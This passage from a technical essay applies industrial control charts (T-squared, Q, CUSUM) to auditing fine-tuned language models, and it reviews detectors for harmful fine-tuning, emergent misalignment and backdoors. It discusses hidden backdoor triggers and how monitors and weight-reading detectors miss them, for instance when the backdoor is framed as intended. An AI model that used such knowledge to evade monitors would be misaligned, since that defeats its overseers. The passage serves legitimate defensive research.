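$$Q_{\text{lim}} = \theta_1\left[1 + \frac{z\sqrt{2\theta_2 h_0^2}}{\theta_1} + \frac{\theta_2 h_0(h_0-1)}{\theta_1^2}\right]^{1/h_0}, \qquad h_0 = 1 - \frac{2\theta_1\theta_3}{3\theta_2^2}$$

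where $z$ is 2.33 for a 99% limit. The thermometers have one discarded component with variance 0.1, so $h_0$ is 1/3 and the formula gives 0.659. The exact limit is 0.663.

Both approximations assume normal residuals, and the versions based on $\theta_k$ also assume that every reading comes from the same distribution. SAE residuals violate the second assumption because some tokens are consistently harder to reconstruct than others. Suppose Q, as a share of the activation's squared length, averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier illustration. If the residual's variance is spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, the formulas based on $\theta_k$ imply a standard deviation of 0.005 and a 99% limit of 0.211. Almost 40% of ordinary tokens would exceed that limit. Box's approximation, fitted to the observed mean and variance, has 32 degrees of freedom instead of 3,584 and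 gives a limit of 0.334.

The second limit is far better, but it still assumes that the upper tail follows a scaled chi-squared distribution. In a model with massive activations, no single scaled chi-squared distribution fits both the few tokens with huge errors and the rest.

### Limits from held-out data

An auditor can avoid assuming any distribution by computing the statistic on normal cases and setting the limit at a value that only 1% of them exceed. Centofanti does this with the tuning data, which is separate from the data used to fit the model. For the T-squared chart in *OperAItor*, the F distribution gives a 99% limit of about 42, but the actual limit is 67.9, probably because the plant's normal readings don't follow a bell curve.

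This method only requires new normal cases to resemble the held-out ones. If they are interchangeable, a new case exceeds the largest of $m$ held-out values with probability $1/(m+1)$. Using the largest value from Centofanti's 40 tuning voyages as the control limit therefore gives a false alarm rate of about 2.4%, and a rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases. Centofanti also halves the permitted rate for each statistic because either chart can raise an alarm, so keeping the overall rate at 1% requires 199 cases.

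The cases must be held out because a model fits its own training data more closely than it fits new data. Westerhuis and colleagues recount that engineers who set limits for Q from training residuals got too many false alarms on new batches. One researcher concluded that they should use 99.9% limits instead of 99%. Later work tested each normal batch against a model fitted to all the others. The residuals were usually larger, and 99% limits set from them were sufficient.

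In *The effect of the size of the training set* (2004), Ramaker, van Sprang and colleagues found in simulations that using the wrong number of components can also seriously distort the false alarm rate. Small training sets made the rate worse, and leaving out one case at a time only partly solved the problem. An SAE's dictionary size and number of active features act like the number of components, but they should distort the rate less if the auditor sets the limit on held-out data for that exact SAE.

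Removing outliers from the normal data can also cause false alarms. Westerhuis and colleagues simulated 50 normal batches of a polymerization process, found two above the 99% T-squared limit and removed them before fitting the final model. If the limit is accurate, two or more of 50 normal batches will exceed it about 9% of the time. Removing such batches makes the remaining data look more uniform than the process is, so the new limits are too tight. An auditor would make the same mistake by discarding harmless fine-tuned models because they look odd.

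Westerhuis and colleagues propose dividing each residual by its normal standard deviation for that sensor and moment before squaring it. In the simulated process, this standardized Q exceeded its 95% limit for one contaminated batch, where ordinary Q had stayed well below its own limit. That is only one batch, and a normal batch also slightly exceeded the new limit, but the idea suits language models. For example, early tokens are easier to reconstruct, so an auditor could give each position in a document its own normal range.

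### Neighbouring tokens are not independent

Language-model activations depend strongly on the activations at earlier positions. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) modeled each activation as a combination of earlier ones, and the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of its variance. Some of this is due to chance, since 500 random directions would explain 14% of a vector with 3,584 dimensions. They also found that the correlations change with position and that activations occupy more dimensions later in a text.

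The dependence affects both statistics. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature fired, later activations stayed aligned with its direction for a few tokens or many, depending on the feature. Earlier feature activations also predicted part of the SAE's later reconstruction error, but not when they came from shuffled documents.

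A limit on single tokens can survive this. If 1% of normal tokens exceed it, the rate is 1% even when the alarms come in clusters. Averages are more vulnerable. If a statistic has standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho_k$ between tokens $k$ positions apart, the average over $n$ tokens has variance

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right]$$

Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*, use the matrix version of this formula to set T-squared limits for averages of dependent readings. An auditor who ignores the sum in the brackets sets the limit too low. The table shows the effect on the average of a 1,000-token document, if the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional token of distance:

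| Correlation between neighbouring tokens | Equivalent number of independent tokens | Actual false alarm rate of a nominal 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 667 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 334 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 53 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 43% |

Real correlations won't follow such a simple pattern, since features persist for different lengths of time. The easiest solution is to average each statistic within a document and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of those averages across documents. This works for any kind of dependence within a document, provided the documents are independent.

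Dependence over time can also change how a PCA monitor divides variation between T-squared and Q. In *Impact of Autocorrelation on Principal Components*, Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015) simulated five sensors and kept enough components to explain 90.1% of the variance. Two or three components were enough when readings were independent over time. When the sensors had strong but different dependence over time, the correlations between them weakened and the model needed up to five. In one case it nearly always kept all five, which left no residual for Q to monitor. A fixed SAE dictionary avoids this problem.

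### Testing for any change or for unusual change

A chart with an accurate control limit can still test the wrong hypothesis. If the auditor estimates normal behavior from the base model, the chart tests whether the model has changed at all. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states the null hypothesis for this test as $\theta_0 = \theta_1$, where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the model's parameters before and after a possible change.

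Someone who rents access to a model and can't see its parameters can still test its outputs for signs of change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and compared the average log probabilities of the first output token. They could detect a single step of full fine-tuning on one example, though LoRA changes were harder to find. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of longer outputs and simulates 1,000 results for an unchanged model to estimate how unusual the observed difference is.

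An auditor with both sets of parameters doesn't need these statistics to tell whether the model changed, because comparing the files will show it. In a paired comparison, an unchanged model gives a difference of zero on every token, apart from any numerical noise, and a fine-tuned model almost never does. With enough tokens, every fine-tuned model therefore fails the test, even if the change is very small. For example, if the paired difference in Q has a standard deviation of 0.016 between tokens, a million independent tokens are enough to detect an average increase of 0.00005, which a new component 0.7% as long as the activation would cause.

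Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. To avoid excessive sensitivity, they raised an alarm only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly tests. A 1% false alarm rate would have produced about 3,750 false alarms over that many tests.

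A limit of 12 standard deviations would be far too strict for a normal variable, but each test compared two adjacent 24-hour windows, so consecutive tests shared most of their data and their noise was probably correlated. The true false alarm rate is still unknown. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers, but two didn't reply and the other two said they couldn't share details.

The fixed minimum is a crude tolerance, an amount of change that the auditor will accept. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with a built-in tolerance that examines a model's outputs one after another while controlling the false alarm rate. The paper applies the test to toxicity and translation quality, where a user can say how much change would matter. It is harder to say how much extra Q would matter, but a benign reference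 set can provide an answer.

### How many harmless models an auditor needs

With a benign reference set, the fine-tuned model becomes the unit of replication. A million tokens from one harmless model still count as one example of harmless fine-tuning. If harmless models differ in their average Q by a standard deviation $\tau$, and the paired difference has standard deviation $s$ between tokens, a model's measured average has variance

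$$\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Extra tokens shrink only the second term. With $\tau = 0.005$ and $s = 0.016$, going from 1,000 independent tokens to a million reduces the standard deviation from 0.00503 to 0.00500. A 99% limit then lies 0.0116 above the harmless average. A new component that fires on every token would have to be about 11% as long as the activation to push a typical model over that limit.

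An auditor with few harmless models can assume that their averages follow a bell curve. The limit is then the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is larger when there are fewer models, because the estimates of the mean and standard deviation are less certain. Alternatively, the auditor can use the largest average among the harmless models as the limit.

To verify the false alarm rate, the auditor needs harmless models that were not used to set the limit. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no alarms in $n$ models is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so seeing no alarms shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$.

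| Harmless models | 1% limit assuming a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean | False alarm rate with the largest value as the limit | Upper bound on the rate after no alarms in this many new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.96 | 9.1% | 26% |
| 30 | 2.50 | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 2.34 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Showing that the false alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless models, in addition to those used to set the limit. If one of the 300 raises an alarm, it takes about 475.

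The models also have to be independent. Three hundred adapters trained on the same data with different random seeds are closer to one example than to 300. If an auditor trains 10 models on each of 30 datasets, and models trained on the same dataset have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 models give about as much information as 55 independent ones.

Running 300 models would take about 13 GPU-hours at the two and a half minutes per million tokens estimated earlier for Gemma 2 2B, plus the time to run the SAE. Finding the models is harder. The auditor could download published models, but can't be sure that all of them are harmless. If the limit is the largest value in the set, a single harmful model can raise it enough to hide others like it.

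The reference models should also resemble the model under test. The normal effect of fine-tuning on FVU varies between model families, so each base model probably needs its own reference set. A reference set of small adapters would make a fully fine-tuned model look abnormal just because more training changed it more. All the models should process the same text, because the choice of text can affect FVU more than fine-tuning does.

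Centofanti describes a control chart that could help account for differences in the amount of training. It uses regression to predict the monitored quantity from other measurements, then monitors the difference between the predicted and actual values. An auditor could predict Q from the average distance between the base and fine-tuned activations. An alarm would then mean that Q is high for a change of that size, which is closer to what the hypothesis is about. The regression needs enough harmless models at each size of change, and nobody seems to have tried this chart on fine-tuned models.

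### Several charts at once

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. With a T-squared and a Q chart for each, the auditor has 52 chances of a false alarm. If each chart has a rate of 1% and the charts are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm on a harmless model is

$$1 - 0.99^{52} \approx 41\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of charts. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each chart's rate can be only 0.019%. If the chart's values follow a bell curve, this moves the limit from 2.33 to 3.55 standard deviations above the mean, so a change has to be about 50% larger to reach it. Without assuming a bell curve, the auditor would need about 5,200 harmless models to set limits this strict.

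Using Yue and Qin's combined index at each layer halves the number of charts. With 26 independent charts, each with a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 23%.

The charts are unlikely to be independent anyway, because each layer adds to the activation it receives. Bonferroni keeps the overall rate below 1% for any pattern of correlation, but is stricter than necessary when the charts tend to move together. A better method is to:

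1. take each harmless model in turn and measure how many standard deviations each of its 52 values lies above the average of the other harmless models
2. record only the largest of the 52
3. set a single limit from these largest values

If the auditor sets the control limit at the highest value recorded from 99 harmless models, the overall false alarm rate is about 1%, regardless of how the charts are correlated. The rate is approximate because the auditor compares a new model with all 99 harmless models, but each harmless model with only the other 98. After an alarm, the auditor can still see which statistic and layer caused it.

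### Monitoring checkpoints during training

A developer could also run the charts during fine-tuning, on checkpoints saved at regular intervals. The useful measure is then the average run length, which is the average number of checkpoints up to and including the first alarm. If checkpoints are independent and each has a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the average run length when there is no fault is $1/\alpha$. A rate of 1% gives 100 checkpoints, and the 0.27% rate traditionally used in factories gives about 370.

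Over a training run with 100 checkpoints, a false alarm rate of 1% per checkpoint would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Reducing that to 5% requires a rate of 0.051% per checkpoint, or an average run length of about 1,950 checkpoints. Stricter limits delay real alarms. If a fault raises the statistic by two standard deviations, the 1% limit detects it after 2.7 checkpoints on average, and the stricter limit after about 10.

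Checkpoints are far from independent, because each one continues from the last. Vanhatalo and Kulahci's simulations with five sensors show the effect on both charts. They aimed for an average run length of 370 and ignored the dependence when setting the limits:

| Correlation between consecutive readings, all sensors | T-squared run length | Q run length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 417 | 489 |
| 0.9 | 603 | 648 |
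| −0.9 | 832 | 923 |

When runs without a false alarm get longer, real faults also take longer to detect. In a simulation with two sensors, T-squared took an average of 1.2 readings to detect the sensors shifting in opposite directions when the readings were independent, and 12 when consecutive readings had a correlation of 0.9.

Estimating normal variation from the differences between consecutive checkpoints would be a much worse mistake. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart* (Vanhatalo and Kulahci, 2015) shows that this method underestimates the covariance when consecutive readings are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.95, the estimate is only 5% of the true variance, which makes T-squared 20 times too large. For two sensors with the usual limit of about 11, roughly three quarters of normal readings would then raise an alarm.

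They also correct limits by simulation, generating 100,000 normal sequences of 500 readings and recording the largest T-squared in each. They then set the limit so that the share of sequences exceeding it matches the intended false alarm rate. A developer could do the same with complete harmless training runs. Using the largest value from 19 such runs as the limit would give a 5% chance of a false alarm per run, without assuming anything about how checkpoints depend on each other.

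Harmless fine-tuning also moves the model steadily further from the base model, so a single limit for the whole run would be too loose at the start and too tight at the end. To use Nomikos and MacGregor's method for batch processes, the developer would subtract the average of the harmless runs at the same step from each value and divide by their spread at that step before looking for the largest value. The runs would need similar lengths and learning rates for the steps to be comparable.

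Chauvin and colleagues suggest cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts for changes too small to stand out in a single test. If $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations that checkpoint $t$ lies above normal, the chart tracks

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit such as 4. For independent checkpoints, this gives an average run length of about 336 without a fault. A lasting shift of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 per checkpoint, so the chart detects it after about eight. An ordinary chart with the same false alarm rate would take about 25. But a harmless run that stays slightly above average for many checkpoints also builds up a large sum, so the developer should set the limit from complete harmless runs here too.

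## Detectors that have been tested on changed models

An auditor can calculate how many harmless models a benign reference set needs, but has to test a real detector to learn how often it raises false alarms. Several groups have tested detectors that score activations or weights after a change to the model or its inputs. Most of these detectors resemble T-squared. None scores an SAE's residual, so there is still almost no evidence on how Q would perform.

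Many of the tests report an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Calculating it doesn't require a control limit, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if its limit is badly set.

### Scoring a whole model through a dictionary

*CANARY*, which Swapnil Parekh published in June 2026, looks for models whose fine-tuning data contained some harmful examples. It runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and takes the difference $\Delta$ between their activations at the last token. It then passes this difference through an SAE trained on the base model:

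$$S = \left\|\,\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{mask}(\mathrm{Enc}(\Delta))\big)\right\|^2$$

Enc and Dec are the SAE's encoder and decoder. The mask removes features that mostly respond to style and formatting. A model's score is the average of $S$ over the prompts.

CANARY's score resembles T-squared because it measures movement along the dictionary's directions, but it doesn't divide by each feature's normal variance. The mask has a similar effect because it ignores features that are usually very active. CANARY discards any part of $\Delta$ that the dictionary can't reconstruct, so a new direction outside the dictionary would add nothing to the score. It also applies an SAE trained on whole activations to activation differences, a mismatch that made Prasanth K's reconstruction errors hard to interpret.

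In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on medical advice, of which 1% to 20% was harmful. The normal cases were copies of the model fine-tuned only on harmless advice. The AUROC was 1.000 at every percentage of harmful advice, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.997 to 1.000 at 1%. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the score doesn't respond to every change in the training data.

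The contaminated and clean models' scores differed by 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and by only 3.67 at 20%. This is odd because *CANARY* includes a formula for the smallest detectable contamination rate that assumes the score rises in proportion to contamination. If it did, the difference at 20% would have been about 66 standard deviations. A little harmful data may have the same effect as a lot, or the contaminated and clean models may have differed in some other way.

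The control limit is two standard deviations above the mean of the clean models. Parekh says the false alarm rate is below 2.5% "by construction", but this is true only if the scores follow a bell curve and the mean and standard deviation are known exactly. Estimating them from five clean models would raise the rate to about 7%. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the rate could be as high as 20%, even with perfect estimates. Parekh also reports no false positives on benign fine-tuning, but gives the number of training runs only as "multiple".

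At 5% contamination, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on three of the four model families, but only about 0.82 on SmolLM2-1.7B. If the SmolLM2 scores follow bell curves with equal spread for clean and contaminated models, the two-standard-deviation limit would catch only about 24% of the contaminated ones. Parekh attributes the weak result to the spread of the clean scores, which have a standard deviation of 578 for SmolLM2 and 0.59 for Qwen. But detection depends on how large the shift is relative to the standard deviation. Because the score is a squared length, activations 31 times as long would produce that difference in standard deviation without making detection harder.

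Parekh also used the score to pick out harmful prompts, with an AUROC of 0.96. The length of the raw activation difference had an AUROC of 0.88, so the SAE and mask helped. Comparing the two models' output probabilities also gave 0.96 without an SAE, but the SAE also shows an auditor which features changed.

### Watching seven chosen directions

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful content starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues built a monitor that checks for it every ten training steps (*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, 2026).

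Before fine-tuning, the method finds a direction in the model's activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For harmlessness, the model is given 30 questions under five system prompts that call for safe behaviour and five that call for the opposite. The harmlessness direction is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts, scaled to length one.

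At each checkpoint, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and measures how far the average activation has moved along each of seven directions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, uses these seven measurements to predict what share of the model's answers are misaligned. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

Like T-squared, this monitor measures only movement within a fixed space, but it was fitted to labelled training runs to identify which movements accompany misalignment. A checkpoint counts as normal if GPT-4o judged no more than 6% of its answers misaligned.

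The main test covered 36 training runs on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets that the random forest had not seen. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is 0.4% to 4.4%, accounting for similarity between checkpoints from the same run.

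All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe produced one, but 12 runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 22% per run. All 12 used the same dataset of number sequences, which was designed to cause misalignment but didn't in these models.

Nghiem and colleagues tried simpler detectors on the same checkpoints, including one that uses a base-model SAE. Each detector in this table flagged 2.0% of the safe checkpoints:

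| What the detector measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 0.989 |
| Movement along seven principal components | 18.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the average change | 24.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE features of the average change | 40.1% | 0.963 |

The SAE detector ranked checkpoints about as well as a detector based on the length of the change, but it missed far more of the dangerous ones. The misses therefore seem to be partly a calibration problem, since a lower alarm threshold would have caught more dangerous checkpoints. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because it encoded the average change instead of individual activations.

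The length of the change works surprisingly well as a detector, even though it ignores direction. Much of what these detectors pick up may therefore be how far training has moved the model, which would be a problem because harmless training can also move a model a long way. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and on harmless answers to the same questions. For Llama, the harmless training moved the model 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. These results are the study's best evidence that direction helps separate harmful from harmless fine-tuning.

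The control limit transfers less well than the signal to other fine-tuning methods and larger models. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA to full fine-tuning, the monitors still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 but missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints. A random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating it on that model cut the share it missed to 16.4%.

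The monitor also needs examples of the fault, as Tamura and Tsujita's method for choosing components does. Without the datasets on harmful advice and extreme sports, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. It also gives little warning. In 16 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the bad behaviour. It came earlier in four runs and later in the other four.

### Hotelling's statistic on models with a hidden rule

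Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested scores much closer to the T-squared formulas. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about ten sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group (such as Alice) and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another (such as Bob).

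The normal data were the fine-tuned model's own activations on easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors then had to distinguish the two groups on harder questions with names not in the normal data. This tests whether a detector can detect unusual behaviour within one model, whereas an audit of fine-tuning compares two models.

Three of the scores are close to versions of T-squared defined earlier. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations is Hotelling's original statistic, and the same distance on SAE features, with correlations ignored, is $T^2_{\text{diag}}$. Johnston and colleagues also counted the active features that had never fired on normal questions, which are the ones whose estimated variance is zero. The SAE came from the base version of Llama. These are the average AUROCs for the Llama models:

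| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hotelling's statistic on raw activations | 0.741 |
| Diagonal T-squared on SAE features | 0.729 |
| Number of previously unseen features | 0.737 |

The SAE dictionary did not improve detection. The count of unseen features and Hotelling's statistic did well on the same questions and layers, and their results had a correlation of 0.99. An auditor might still prefer the SAE because its features are easier to interpret, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to raise more correct alarms.

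An AUROC of 0.74 is too low for a useful control chart. If the scores for normal and abnormal cases followed bell curves with equal spread, a limit with a 1% false alarm rate would catch about 8% of the abnormal cases. Johnston and colleagues didn't set limits or report false alarm rates.

Results also varied widely between subjects, which the average doesn't show. Diagonal T-squared had an AUROC of 1.000 on multiplication questions, but on judging sentiment, the average across all detectors for Llama was 0.528, close to chance, even though the model had learned the faulty rule. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, a blog post about the same project, concludes that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods don't reliably detect. The group then made the work a lower priority.

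The separation between the two groups of activations explains much of the variation in the detectors' performance. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as the squared distance between the groups' averages divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, meaning that the averages were less than a tenth of a typical deviation apart.

They also found that an earlier version of the test was too easy. It used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. Adding more names made detection harder on most question sets.

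The researchers could have calculated Q from the same SAE by measuring its reconstruction error on each question. That would have taken little extra work and shown whether the residual contained anything that Hotelling's statistic missed.

### Control charts on a network's embeddings

The nearest precedent in process monitoring keeps the model fixed and detects changes in the data. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2022) monitors a network's embeddings, which are activations from a late layer. Its main experiment uses an image classifier with 16-dimensional embeddings.

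Their charts rely on data depth, a measure of how central a point is among a set of normal points. One of the depths they test is

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + T^2}$$

where $T^2$ is Hotelling's original statistic. For each new image, the chart finds the share of normal points that are at least as far from the centre. It raises an alarm if that share is 5% or less. With this depth, the result is a T-squared chart whose limit comes from the data instead of a formula.

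The classifier sorted photographs into ten classes. For the normal points in each class, Malinovskaya and colleagues took the training images that the network had classified correctly with the most confidence. They then tested the chart on 10,000 new images from the same ten classes and 400 images of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets:

| Normal images per class | False alarms on familiar classes | Alarms on unfamiliar classes |
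|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 43% | 88% |
| 4,000 | 34% | 79% |

The intended false alarm rate was 5%, but at other depths the rate was at least 30%. Malinovskaya and colleagues point to misclassified images, most of which raised alarms, and to the test images being more spread out than the normal ones.

Choosing only confident images explains only part of the excess. Each class had 5,000 training images, so a set of 4,000 leaves out the least confident fifth. If new images were like the training images, at most 24% would raise an alarm, even if every image like the excluded ones did so ($0.8 \times 5\% + 20\%$). The actual rate was 34%, and 29% for images the network classified correctly. The rest of the excess is probably because the network had trained on the normal images and not on the new ones. Westerhuis and colleagues describe the same problem with limits set from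 training residuals.

### Triggers that never appear in the auditor's text

Both charts can miss a backdoor if its trigger, such as the year 2024 in the model that Kumar built, never occurs in the auditor's text.

*Watch the Weights* avoids part of this problem by starting from the parameters. It subtracts each of the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned version and applies singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into simple parts:

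$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W\, a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\, u_i$$

Each part responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and writes along one output direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Suppose a backdoor adds a single part with strength 5, and only the trigger phrase produces an input $a$ with any component along $v$. On all other text, $v^\top a$ is zero and the two models give identical outputs, so a paired comparison finds no difference. If the trigger makes $v^\top a$ equal to 2, the output moves by 10 along $u$. The decomposition recovers $u$, $v$ and the strength from the weights, without running the model.

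The method takes the 20 strongest output directions from two matrices in each layer. It runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary chats and records the range of cosine similarities, from lowest to highest, between the model's activations and each direction. The monitor then flags a later input if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range. The auditor doesn't need an example of the trigger in advance, but the monitor can't flag the backdoor until someone uses it.

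This method resembles a set of small T-squared charts, one for each direction, except that the directions come from the fine-tuning. It therefore doesn't distinguish new directions from old ones unless the auditor also checks how much the base model used each one.

After $n-1$ normal inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new minimum or maximum for a given direction, and so causes a false alarm, is at most $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the overall false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% requires about 256,000 normal inputs. The measured rates on ordinary chats were between 0.2% and 0.7%.

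The tests covered 55 backdoored models in nine setups. In eight setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of completions that contained the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary chats and so widened the normal ranges.

*Watch the Weights* also tested a simpler score based on the size of the difference between the two models' activations. At a 2% false alarm rate, it caught 97% of triggered prompts for one model but only 12% for another. An activation-based statistic can therefore miss a backdoor even when the trigger is present, although this result doesn't show whether T-squared or Q would miss it.

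### False alarms on harmless models

The rates in *Watch the Weights* are shares of inputs, not of models. Two papers from November 2026 measured how often detectors that compare weights wrongly flag a whole model.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets its control limit at the highest score among held-out clean models. Every backdoored model in the study exceeded this limit, but so did two of six clean models when some of the six were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The original false alarm rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe. Rescaling every weight change to a typical size removed both false alarms and kept every detection in that run. With only six clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. For one of the three base models, only one clean model was used to set the limit.

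*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) has a much larger set of clean updates. A language model read a one-page summary of each weight change and flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%) and 40 of 47 backdoored ones. If the clean updates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is about 0.9% to 4.5%. However, when the instructions described the backdoor's behaviour as intended, the language model flagged only one of the 47 backdoored updates.

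The detectors that score activations have weaker evidence on false alarms:

| Detector | Closest statistic | Normal cases | What was tested | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CANARY* | T-squared without scaling | Clean fine-tuned models | Four model families, several runs | None reported, number of runs unclear |
| Nghiem and colleagues | T-squared on seven directions, with labels | Checkpoints with at most 6% misaligned answers | 36 training runs in the main test | 2.0% of safe checkpoints |
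| Johnston and colleagues | T-squared | Easy questions with Alice-like names | Two base models, about ten question sets | Not reported |
| Malinovskaya and colleagues | T-squared with a limit from data | Confidently classified training images | One fixed image classifier in the main test | 30–54%, with a target of 5% |
| *Watch the Weights* | A range for each direction of weight change | Ordinary chats | 55 backdoored models | 0.2–0.7% of inputs |

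### Whether test models are too easy

Researchers often make test models by fine-tuning on a single narrow subject, which may leave unusually obvious traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, some kept a word secret and one had been trained to love cats.

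One study ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the differences between their activations at the first five tokens. The study then added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke, a model trained on false facts about baking gave something like a cake recipe.

An AI agent that saw these activation results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but didn't see the activation results did so for 39%.

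The web text had nothing to do with baking, so fine-tuning must have shifted the model's activations in a similar way on almost any text. A chart detects this kind of change most easily. By the earlier calculation, a component that appears on only 1% of tokens takes 10,000 times as many tokens to detect as one that appears on every token.

Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. A model trained only on documents about cakes can reduce its training loss by favoring text about cakes whatever the input. Removing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer identify the purpose of the fine-tuning on average, although some models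 also learned the false facts less well.

This objection applies to some detectors more than others. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same kinds of narrow bad advice that Minder and colleagues found easy to read from activations. The objection applies less to CANARY, because its clean and contaminated models both trained on medical advice and should share most of any constant shift. Johnston and colleagues compared inputs within a single model, where a constant shift cancels out, and their detectors had some of the worst results. This is what one would expect if constant shifts explained the other detectors' success, but the tasks differ too much to prove it.

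The effects of broad fine-tuning seem harder to detect. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training with their method. *Watch the Weights* reports a similar result for OLMo, a chat model with public training data. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples in OLMo's two fine-tuning datasets, but none of the roughly 1,000 directions the method labelled was about politics. The paper suggests that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour much. If so, there was little to detect, but an auditor looking for a small harmful part of a large dataset should not expect results as good as those on narrowly fine-tuned test models.

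Many real models are fine-tuned narrowly, however, including the insurer's model trained on flooded basements. Minder and colleagues could also read the narrow training when they compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training, even though chat training had changed the model much more. For these models, the tests may measure detection fairly realistically but understate false alarms. A harmless model trained only on insurance claims should also develop a constant shift, and could exceed limits based on general chat models. The benign reference set therefore needs harmless models trained as narrowly as the model under test.

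## Contribution plots and the features behind an alarm

Even a well-calibrated chart shows only that a fine-tuned model is abnormal, not what fine-tuning changed. After an alarm, process engineers use a contribution plot, a bar chart that divides the statistic among the sensors, and first check the sensor with the tallest bar. This is sometimes the wrong sensor, and an auditor who divides a statistic among SAE features can make a similar mistake.

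### Dividing the statistics among the sensors

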